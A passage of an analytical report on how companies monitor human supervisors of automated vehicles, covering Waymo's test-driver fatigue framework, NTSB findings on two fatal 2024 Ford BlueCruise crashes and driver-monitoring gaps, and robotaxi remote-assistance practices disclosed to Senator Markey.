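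The second alert after a switch to manual control addresses almost exactly what reportedly went wrong in Mountain View. The paper's example is a driver who accidentally taps the accelerator after hitting a pothole. The minivan had already sounded two alerts in 2018, so another might have achieved little. The more important addition is a person outside the car who learns that the driver has not responded and can try to reach them, though at freeway speed this may still be too late.

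In serious cases, the driver may have to pull over, or the company may send someone to retrieve the driver and the car. If a driver is repeatedly tired, the employer can review their schedule, provide more training and, if that fails, restrict or suspend their permission to drive. Drivers get a break largely when they show signs of fatigue or ask for one, and the paper gives no maximum time at the wheel. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, Uber limited drivers to two hours before a break or a change of seat.

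### Checking the alarms and the raters

The software alerts the driver before anyone checks whether it is right. This is reasonable, because a false alarm briefly annoys a driver who is awake, whereas a delay could be disastrous if the driver is asleep. Several trained raters then independently score the live video on a five-level drowsiness scale. Closing the eyes for two seconds or longer counts as "very drowsy", and closing them for more than four seconds counts as "extremely drowsy". When a single rater spots severe fatigue during routine viewing, the line manager also acts at once, before other raters confirm the score.

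Raters should not be able to tell whether a video shows a driver someone has already flagged or one up for a periodic check, because they might see fatigue where they expect it. Mixing the two kinds of video may also reveal drowsy drivers whom the software missed. The paper recommends testing raters on a vetted set of videos before they start, then regularly measuring how closely they agree with one another.

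Waymo had turned to two-person crews after the 2018 crash, but Favaro and colleagues concluded that a second person is not enough. The co-driver sits to the side without a clear view of the driver's face, and may be busy or tired too. In listening sessions, drivers said they took pride in not looking tired and were reluctant to report colleagues they felt close to. They also timed their breaks to suit the other person and assumed all was well until the other person spoke up. These findings make it less likely that keeping two operators in each car would, by itself, have given Uber's line managers a reliable supply of reports.

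### Which of Uber's gaps the framework would close

Uber usually opened cabin video only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Under the Waymo framework, raters periodically review every driver, even without a complaint or an alarm. Raters select and watch the footage, so line managers don't have to take on that extra duty. Because raters score ordinary drives as well as suspicious ones, the company can work out how common fatigue is, which Uber could not do for phone use.

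The framework is weaker on distraction. It mostly targets unintended lapses, and the raters' scale measures drowsiness. If a driver is wide awake but watching television on a phone, as Uber's operator appears to have been, the software may well detect the driver looking down and sound an alert, but raters who apply the scale correctly will record that the driver is not drowsy. The paper says it "may be helpful" for raters to flag phone use as well, and that companies should ban personal devices, but it gives no procedure for what happens after a rater sees one.

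Responsibility for acting on a problem is also divided. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* notes that Waymo's test drivers work for a contractor, Transdev, and the framework leaves decisions about retraining, schedule reviews and suspension largely to the employer. Uber also had discretion, and it kept half of the operators it caught using phones. The framework includes some checks on whether a remedy has worked, such as repeating the survey after a break, but a driver's self-report is less convincing than observing the driver again later.

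### What outsiders can verify

Favaro and colleagues report no figures on how often the software raised an alarm, how many alarms the raters confirmed, how often anyone intervened or whether fatigue declined. They acknowledge that many of the methods need more research to establish whether they work for people monitoring advanced automation. They write that Waymo applies the approach every day, but describe most measures as what a company "should" or "may" do. The paper is therefore better evidence of what Waymo's safety staff thought a good programme required than of what happened on a typical shift.

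Waymo still presents the 2022 paper on its research page without an update, although the company is now much larger. In 2026 it told the US Senate that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody behind the wheel and were giving more than 400,000 rides a week. That February, Waymo (2026) announced that it would begin driverless operation with a sixth-generation system intended for more cities, including some with extreme winters.

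Companies still need test drivers for new hardware and software. Favaro and colleagues object to industry guidance that drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training than those of early ones, since a more capable car leaves the driver with less to do.

Independent researchers can use federal crash reports to assess the safety of Waymo's driverless cars. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used them to estimate that these cars were involved in police-reportable crashes at a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The estimate covers only driving with nobody at the wheel, so it does not measure how well Waymo oversees its test drivers. Workplace safety data do cover those drivers. BGR reports that Transdev recorded 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking, but injury records do not show whether the drivers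 were attentive.

Individual crash reports have the same limitation. In May 2024, a speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle from behind on a Los Angeles freeway shortly before 1 a.m. According to Waymo's report to the federal road safety regulator, cited in The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*, a test driver was in the driver's seat and took manual control after the impact. Those details don't show how alert the driver was before the crash, or whether anyone was watching the cabin video.

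## Ford BlueCruise, 2024: automatic monitoring of private drivers

Waymo's test drivers work for the company or its contractor, so it can have trained people watch them. A carmaker that sells partial automation to the public has far more drivers and no authority over them. Ford's system, BlueCruise, steers and controls speed on mapped highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that its users had covered a billion hands-free miles by autumn 2026. Ford could hardly hire enough people to watch all that driving, and few customers would accept being watched by them, so it relies on software in the car to monitor drivers.

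In early 2024 two drivers using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles within eight days of each other, and three people died. In both cars, the monitoring software rated the driver attentive for the five seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes from the cars' own records and describes in detail how the software worked and what data reached Ford.

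### The two crashes

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a 44-year-old man was driving a 2022 Mustang Mach-E east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit. He was following directions on the car's touchscreen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. Investigators never established why it was there, though its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment. The road was lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

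At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving another 2022 Mach-E north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. She was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford struck the Elantra, again without braking or swerving, and killed both men. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. At her speed she could have seen the Elantra for about 5 seconds, though a car just ahead of her that swerved around it may have blocked her view for part of that time.

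As in Tempe, the car's other safeguards were unlikely to make up for an inattentive driver. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but Ford told investigators that it did not expect such a system to recognise a stationary vehicle with enough confidence at high speed at night. The owner's manual did not specifically mention either limitation.

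### How the software judges attention

A camera on top of the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head whenever BlueCruise is on. The software assigns the driver's gaze to one of several zones, including the windscreen, the instrument display behind the wheel, the central touchscreen, the side windows and the footwells. It counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen. A timer starts when the driver looks away from it, and after 5 seconds the software treats the driver as distracted.

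The first alert is usually a message on the instrument display and a chime. A driver already looking at that display gets only the message at first, followed by the chime 3 seconds later if the driver has still not looked up. The car then gives a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel. If the driver ignores all these alerts, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if the lane lines are not visible.

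The timer resets to zero as soon as the camera detects a forward look, even one of only 0.2 seconds. The software requires a longer look if the driver was looking far from the road, such as at the floor, when the chime sounded, but Ford described such cases as atypical.

This rule limits the length of each look away from the road, but not the share of time a driver spends looking away. Suppose a driver looks down for 4.8 seconds, glances up for 0.2 seconds and keeps repeating this. The timer never reaches 5 seconds, so the driver never gets an alert. The driver watches the road for 2.4 seconds of each minute. At 75 mph, the car travels about 530 feet during each look down.

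Looking at the road for 0.2 seconds is very little to require before allowing another 5 seconds of looking elsewhere. A quick reset does have some benefit for careful drivers, because the software treats the side windows as inattentive zones and so counts checking for traffic before a lane change as time "off the road". A stricter rule would give these drivers more alerts, which they might come to resent.

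### San Antonio: many short glances

The San Antonio driver received two alerts with a chime, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Each meant that he had looked away from the road for at least 5 seconds, or at the instrument display for at least 8. When the second alert sounded, the Honda was about 880 feet ahead. The alerts did not escalate, so he presumably looked up.

The car's monitoring module saved the last 5 seconds of data, and by then he was looking at the touchscreen again. The table applies Ford's timer rule to the glances the NTSB lists.

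| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Ford's timer at the end of the glance | Total time off the road since recording began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Touchscreen, 1.4 s | At least 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road, 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Touchscreen, 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road, 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Touchscreen, 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road, 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

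He watched the road for a total of 1 second out of 5, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. (One passage of the report gives the total as 0.4 seconds, but the individual glances it lists add up to 1 second.) The software gave no alert during this period. It rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, even though the variables behind that rating were supposed to reflect his gaze pattern over time.

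Such brief glances are little help to a driver who expects an empty road. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people spotted hazards in very short clips of driving, but half of the clips contained a hazard. In another experiment, where only 1 percent of scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden and obvious ones 57 percent of the time. The San Antonio driver also had to notice that the Honda was stationary. On a quiet road at night, the main clue was that the car appeared to grow larger, which is hard to judge in 0.4 seconds.

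Each glance at the touchscreen lasted less than 2 seconds, the maximum that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, recommends in its design guidelines for in-car devices. To catch these glances, Ford would have had to cut its 5-second limit to below 2 seconds or program the software to add the glances together.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, requires cars seeking its top rating to warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. The count restarts only after the driver has looked at the road for 2 seconds. The car must also warn a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds at a time. A driver who kept looking at a screen for 1.6 seconds and then at the road for 0.4 seconds would get a warning after about 12 seconds under Euro NCAP's rule but never under Ford's.

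It is less certain that the European rule would have prevented this crash. The driver is known to have looked away for 10 to 13 of the last 30 seconds before impact, and he may have looked away at other times too. The NTSB's figure is 14 to 20 seconds, but it includes the whole of the look that set off the first alert, most of which came more than 30 seconds before impact. Looking away for 10 to 13 seconds is enough to reach the European limit, provided he never looked ahead for 2 seconds in between. If he looked ahead for that long after the second alert, the count would have restarted and stood at no more than 5 seconds when he hit the Honda.

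The 3-second limit on single looks would have made a more definite difference, because the second alert would have sounded at least 2 seconds earlier. But the driver had already received an alert with 8 seconds to spare, and he was looking at the screen again within about 3 seconds. If a driver can dismiss a warning with a glance, the system does little to check whether the driver has seen what is ahead.

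### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

In the Philadelphia car, the software recorded the driver's gaze as on the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. The monitoring module also saved one picture, taken 2 seconds before impact. It shows her sitting upright and facing forward with her eyes open. Her left hand, at the edge of the frame, is wrapped around a dark object with a straight bottom and curved sides.

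Investigators suspected that this was a phone. In November 2024 they recreated her position in another Mach-E at a Ford site in Michigan, with a man slightly taller than her in the driver's seat. He looked in turn at markers on the windscreen, markers just below it and a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, while investigators noted which zone the software reported. The software classified him as looking at the instruments when he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, but as looking through the windscreen when he looked at a phone held there, whether upright or sideways.

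The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The software can estimate the direction of the driver's gaze, but a phone held in the driver's line of sight lies in the same direction as the road, so better gaze tracking alone would not solve the problem. The software correctly classified looks just below the windscreen in five of six trials, and in the sixth it wavered between two zones. To detect the phone, Ford would need a camera with a different view or software that recognises how people hold a phone.

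The test, which used one person and one phone in a parked car, shows that the software could be fooled in this way but does not prove that this happened in Philadelphia. Investigators never obtained the driver's phone. Her records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but they would not show whether she was using an app. The NTSB suggests that she held the phone where she did to avoid alerts. This is plausible because she had received one 26 seconds before impact, but people may also rest a phone on the wheel because it is comfortable.

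Better phone detection might not have prevented the crash either, because she was drunk and driving 27 mph over the limit. The monitoring camera's software was not designed to detect impairment or drowsiness. Ford's separate drowsiness feature measures how unsteadily the driver steers, so it works only while the driver is steering by hand. Ford's customers had much less protection against fatigue than test drivers under Waymo's 2022 framework, in which both software and people check drivers' faces for signs of it.

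A person looking at the saved picture would probably have noticed the object in the driver's hand, which the software did not take into account. But the module saves a picture only after a trigger such as an airbag deployment or sudden braking, and keeps it in the car, so nobody could have used it to warn her.

### What the cars sent to Ford

Ford collected data on how customers used BlueCruise. Both crashed cars were enrolled in two telemetry programmes, which the NTSB calls Telematic One and Telematic Two.

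| | Telematic One | Telematic Two |
|---|---|---|
| Cars included | Those eligible for the programme | A limited number, chosen at random from cars with driver monitoring |
| When it recorded | Every second on roads approved for hands-free driving | When a driver-monitoring variable changed, for example at the start of an alert |
| Main contents | Speed, acceleration, location, lane markings, BlueCruise status, alerts about hands and eyes | Time, speed, odometer reading, eyes on or off the road, alert status |
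| San Antonio | About 10 minutes of the trip, ending 5.5 minutes before the crash | From 25 minutes to 6 seconds before the crash |
| Philadelphia | Nothing from the trip | From 16 minutes to 23 seconds before the crash |

Drivers must agree to share data with Ford before they can use BlueCruise for the first time. Owners can stop sharing data later and keep the feature. Ford removes identifying details and combines the data to evaluate the system as a whole, but it can link a particular car to its records for an investigation. Ford set up both programmes to improve BlueCruise, not to supervise individual drivers or detect crashes.

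Like the alerts, Telematic Two appears to miss brief glances. Its last record from the San Antonio crash was made 6 seconds before impact, but the driver's gaze switched between the touchscreen and the road five times after that. Either the crash interrupted the transmission or the glances were too brief to be recorded. If they were too brief, Ford's engineers could have studied years of this data without seeing how drivers behaved between alerts.

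Ford could still have used the data to evaluate the alerts. The San Antonio driver received two in 21 seconds, which suggests that the first had not restored his attention for long. Ford could count how often a second alert follows a first within, say, 30 seconds, and compare the figure across software versions. If it happened often, Ford would have reason to require drivers to look at the road for longer before the timer resets. This retrospective review of the product would not require anyone to see a customer's face or know a customer's name.

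### How Ford learned of the crashes

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash on 8 March, about two weeks after it happened, because the driver had posted about it on an owners' forum that Ford staff read. It learned of the Philadelphia crash on 4 April, a month after that crash, when the NTSB contacted the company. Two days earlier, a Pennsylvania police officer had asked the NTSB whether it had any experience with BlueCruise.

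Neither telemetry programme transmitted whether the airbags had deployed, so Ford could not reliably identify crashes from either. For the Philadelphia crash, Ford also had data from the Mach-E's emergency calling feature. If the driver has turned it on, this feature automatically calls the emergency services through a paired phone after a crash. The car began trying to call 2 seconds after impact. The feature's data included the airbag deployment, but not whether BlueCruise was on.

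Ford had one record showing that the car had crashed and another showing that BlueCruise had been steering it 23 seconds earlier. The NTSB does not criticise Ford for failing to combine them, and de-identification may have made that harder. But if both records reached Ford promptly, a simple automatic match on the car and the time could have alerted the company within a day. Instead, Ford found out from a federal investigator a month later.

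Under a federal order, carmakers must tell NHTSA about certain crashes involving partial automation once they learn of them. Ford submitted 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, and listed telemetry as its source of information about the crash in only two. One involved a test of an experimental system, and according to the description of the other, the driver told Ford about the crash. The source is unknown for another 11, some of which may have involved telemetry, but there is no clear case of telemetry alerting Ford to a customer's crash.

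Tesla submitted 2,439 reports over the same period and gave telemetry as the source for 83 percent of them. The 70-fold gap in reports is not a measure of relative danger, because the two companies' systems and customers differ, and a carmaker that automatically learns of crashes will report more of them. The NTSB concluded that the national database probably misses some crashes involving partial automation.

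This also makes it harder to judge Ford's claims about safety. Jacobs writes in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford told NHTSA drivers had filed about 2,000 reports since 2021, including roughly three dozen about crashes, nine of them in hands-free mode. Nine crashes would be very few for the half a billion miles that Ford cited, but the count leaves out any crash that the driver did not report, and Ford could easily have missed both of the fatal ones in 2024.

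### Findings, recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause in San Antonio was the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and relied too heavily on BlueCruise. In Philadelphia, it said the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, and possibly also by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone. The Board again cited overreliance on the system. It also listed as a contributing factor Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise, which let a driver use hands-free mode at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

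The Board did not list driver monitoring among the causes or contributing factors of either crash, but addressed it in separate findings. It concluded that Ford's system did not effectively limit distraction because brief looks at the road reset the timer, and that the system would have allowed the Philadelphia driver to use her phone without an alert. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, it named Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. A private driver has no employer to share that responsibility, but Ford did decide how long its customers could look away before the car alerted them.

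The Board made two recommendations to Ford, both for new vehicles. The first is to change the monitoring system so that it warns drivers about short distractions that add up, distinguishes a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and times its alerts to minimize the time drivers spend looking away from the road. The second is to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to reduce the margin, then up to 20 mph, by which drivers can exceed the speed limit when the car adjusts its speed to posted limits. In an April letter to Ford's chief executive, the NTSB (2026) asked for a response within 90 days.

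Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration" and pointed out that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" in BlueCruise (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is true, but it does not answer the Board's criticism that Ford had designed the timer to reset after 0.2 seconds.

A fuller version of the statement, published by ArcaMax, adds that alcohol impairment was "a key factor in these incidents". That is a fair description of the Philadelphia crash. In San Antonio, the driver of the stationary Honda had been drinking, but a police officer found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated. Alcohol may explain why the Honda was stopped in the road, but not why the Ford driver failed to see it or why the software rated him attentive.

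Jacobs reports that Ford has also said BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention". Ford had good reason to doubt that they would, because its own studies before the launch found that many people misunderstood this kind of system. In a trial of General Motors' equivalent, 80 percent of participants missed critical warnings when the system switched off, and a quarter believed the car could keep steering if it lost the lane markings. Ford redesigned its displays and alerts in response, but the changes dealt mainly with confusion over who was in control, and the San Antonio driver appeared to understand BlueCruise well.

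According to Shepardson's Reuters report, which quotes no figures, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy thought both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated BlueCruise. NHTSA was conducting three investigations of the system at the time. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy said she uses adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but avoids its lane-centring feature because she knows she would get distracted.

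The Board considered Ford's combination of a camera and steering-wheel sensing an improvement on earlier systems that had only a wheel sensor. It also approved of Ford's decision to restrict hands-free driving to mapped highways. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that in December 2026 Ford announced a second generation of BlueCruise, developed in-house, that will drive from highway on-ramp to off-ramp under the driver's supervision. Ford will have more reason to count short glances as the system handles more of the journey.

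### Customers' privacy and the case of Tesla

It might seem that Ford could close these gaps by having staff review cabin video, as Uber should have done. But a private car is a very different place from a test vehicle. A vehicle operator is at work, in the company's car, and has agreed to follow its rules. A customer may be driving children to school, arguing with a spouse or going to see a doctor. Passengers have usually agreed to nothing. (Employees have privacy interests too, which a later section discusses.)

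In April 2023 Reuters reported, citing interviews with former employees, that groups of Tesla workers had shared recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The recordings included crashes and a video of a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had assured customers that camera recordings were anonymous and not linked to them or their cars, but several former employees said their work software could show where a recording had been made, which might reveal where the owner lived.

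Much of what Reuters described came from cameras that faced outwards. Tesla has applied a stricter policy to the cabin camera since it began using it to monitor drivers in 2021. It told owners that images would stay in the car unless they switched on data sharing, which would allow the car to send Tesla a short clip after a serious event such as a crash. This is a sensible compromise, because the software can check for inattention on every trip while employees see only a small fraction of the footage. It still depends on Tesla controlling who can open the clips, and the workers in the Reuters report had access to recordings as part of their jobs.

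A carmaker therefore has good reason not to let staff browse customers' cabin video, even if some dangerous habits go unseen. It can improve the alerts in the car and study anonymous counts of how drivers respond to them without anyone watching the video. Privacy is a much weaker reason for not knowing about crashes. A car could report that its airbags had deployed while BlueCruise was on without sending video or identifying the driver, and Ford could have received such a report on the night of each crash.

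## Robotaxi staff outside the driver's seat

Robotaxi passengers are not expected to watch the road, so a company that wants people to supervise its cars has to use its own staff. As driving systems have improved, companies have moved these staff out of the driver's seat and into offices that may be in another state or country. Tesla did this in stages, moving staff first to the passenger seat and then, it appears, to a following car. Cabin cameras cannot monitor staff outside the car. Companies log the advice remote workers give the cars, but most do not disclose how often anyone checks whether it was right.

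### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). The monitors normally sat on the passenger side, where they could see the road but had no steering wheel or pedals.

On 22 January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced rides with no monitor in the car. A rider's video then showed another car following a robotaxi. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* (Hurd, 2026) concluded that the monitors had moved to the following car. That is likely, but BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted that nobody had officially confirmed what the second car was for, and SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* found no public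 explanation from Musk or Tesla. It is not known whether anyone in the following cars could stop a robotaxi.

The change took months to reach the whole fleet. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin cars appeared to be operating fully autonomously. *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (IT之家, 2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, attributes the claim to the founder of Robotaxi Tracker, a website that monitors the fleet, rather than to Tesla. As far as outsiders can tell, remote workers are now the only people supervising these cars.

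Tesla counted 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July, with no "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By 3 September it had passed a million (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts nearly 2 million miles by the end of September and 24 crashes, nine between May and July and 15 in August and September. On these figures, the crash rate fell from roughly one every 42,000 miles to one every 107,000, although Motorhead presents the change as a decline in safety. Neither rate shows what the monitors had contributed, which would require comparing crashes per mile with and without them on similar roads.

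Tesla has not published whether it filmed the monitors who rode in its robotaxis or followed behind them, or whether it reviewed their behaviour. Its ride service in California still has a driver at the wheel, using partial automation. In a February filing to the state's utilities commission, Tesla (2026) wrote that these drivers undergo "routine post-training audits", but did not say how or how often it conducts them.

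### Advising the car and driving it

In remote assistance, a person gives the automated driving system information or advice while the system keeps driving. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle over a network.

The fullest public account of both comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026 he wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven companies replied by letter over the next two months, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks.

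Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond to requests from any car rather than watching particular ones. A car sends a request when its software is uncertain about something, and a free worker usually answers within seconds. The tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A specialised team in the United States handles emergencies. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, a remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

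Workers who answer requests from cars should lose less vigilance over time than vehicle operators, because they respond to prompts instead of scanning for rare hazards. But they can still answer routine questions carelessly. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone replies. Workers who notice this may conclude that most of their answers hardly matter, though no published study has tested whether that happens.

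Waymo also says its cars can stay safe without help. They can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, these requests began to come in faster than staff could answer them at around 5 p.m., and some cars sat at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo (2026) reported to the California commission that its cars had stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times that day in the affected area, though not always because of the lights. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The cars were cautious, as designed, but they added to the city's congestion. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. and later added an alert for sudden surges in such requests. Tesla pointed out in its own filing that its San Francisco cars had completed every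 ride that day, but those cars had human drivers.

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that allows remote driving as such. Its letter to Markey describes this as a last resort, which a worker can begin only at 2 mph or less and which the software caps at 10 mph. (Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used it only in training.)

The speed cap limits the damage from a mistake but does not prevent one. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes during remote driving, both with a safety monitor on board and no passengers. In July 2025 a remote worker took over at the monitor's request, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote worker hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Motorhead has since counted five such crashes in the federal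 data, three of them after Tesla began running cars without monitors. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported one that was formally classified as a remote operator collision. But Motorhead found that in two of the five, Tesla mentioned the remote driver only in the written narrative. Until 2026 Tesla had asked regulators to redact parts of its reports, so outsiders could not have found these cases.

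### What the companies disclosed and withheld

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), published on 31 March, reports that all the companies except Waymo keep their remote workers in the United States. Waymo has sites in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half of its remote workers in each country. Its safety chief had disclosed the Philippine staff at a Senate hearing the day after Markey sent his letters, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Those workers hold Philippine driving licences. The other companies require a US licence, though Motional exempts a few people whose disabilities prevent them from getting one.

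Network delay also varied. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American sites and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility gave a normal range of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Markey's staff consider such delays a safety concern and cite research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but they acknowledge that nobody has set a threshold for remote assistance. A short delay matters more when a person is steering remotely than when a stopped car is waiting several seconds for advice, because a car moving at 10 mph covers over 4 feet in 300 milliseconds. Tesla, the company that permits remote driving, gave no figure for delay.

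None of the seven companies would reveal how often its remote workers intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests was "not material" to understanding its system's performance, but also that publishing it would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress. These claims seem to conflict. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. This shows that the kind of help its cars need has changed, but not whether the amount has.

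Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential, and Zoox referred him to its federal crash reports. Tesla's letter of 26 March did not address the question, although at least two of its cars had crashed by then while a remote worker was driving.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

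At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account and reports that six vehicles passed the bus in all.

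Markey's staff asked whether the worker had a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The worker's location makes a licensing problem unlikely. A slow connection is also a poor explanation, because the car had already stopped for the bus and several vehicles had passed before the worker's answer arrived. The worker may have had a poor view of the lights, taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not signalling, or answered without looking properly. A recording of the worker's screen, with the time taken to reply, would help investigators choose between these explanations. Waymo says it logs every interaction but does not say whether it records screens.

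The case also shows a limit to the companies' assurance that the car will reject unsafe advice. A car can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. Here the car had sent the worker a question its own software could not settle, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. It had stopped, as Texas law requires, and drove on only after the worker gave it the wrong information.

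The NTSB opened its investigation of the Austin incidents in January 2026 and has not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report in 12 to 24 months. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the Board has since added an incident from 25 March.

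NHTSA is investigating Waymo's software. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars for an update meant to stop them passing school buses. NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026 because most of the reported violations had come after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes the Michigan worker's case as part of the same problem. If other violations also followed wrong answers from remote workers, changing the software would not be enough.

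### Who reviews the remote workers

The table summarises what each company told Markey about checking its remote workers' decisions.

| Company | What it records | How it reviews routine decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Each session, linked to the worker's user ID | Reviews sessions to improve its product and policies; no frequency given |
| May Mobility | Workers' screens throughout each shift, and every proposal sent to a car | Queries its database "regularly"; managers also watch live |
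| Motional | Remote interactions | Tracks completed requests and response times; no frequency given |
| Nuro | Detailed logs of interactions | Monitors and audits continuously; no details given |
| Tesla | All remote actions | Audits selected sessions weekly; team leads also check random cases |
| Waymo | Every interaction | Team leads coach workers monthly, using a sample of events |
| Zoox | All of workers' inputs | Tests and audits "regularly"; supervisors also monitor live |

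Tesla and Waymo describe spot-checks at fixed intervals, which on paper are well ahead of Uber's checks in Tempe, but neither company gives the size of the sample. Waymo is far more precise about drug and alcohol testing, and says it randomly tests 45 percent of its remote workers every three months. No company reports how many wrong answers its reviewers found.

Some companies explain what they do after a worker makes a mistake. Waymo immediately withdraws the worker's certification and requires retraining, and Tesla takes the worker off duty for coaching. May Mobility turns the event into a training simulation, counsels the worker and dismisses anyone whose errors persist, which implies that someone checks the worker again later. In 2025 Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its programme, including a several-day visit to one site. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that its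 practices followed the industry's guidance, but that finding does not show how often workers are right.

Remote workers' decisions are easier to review than a driver's attention. A reviewer can compare the answer "No" with the video of the bus in under a minute, whereas judging a vehicle operator may mean watching long footage of them looking at the road. Engineers also have their own reasons to review the records, as Uber's did with its road footage. Motional, for instance, trains its software on path plans that people have reviewed. But engineers who want to know why a car needed help may not check whether the worker was paying attention.

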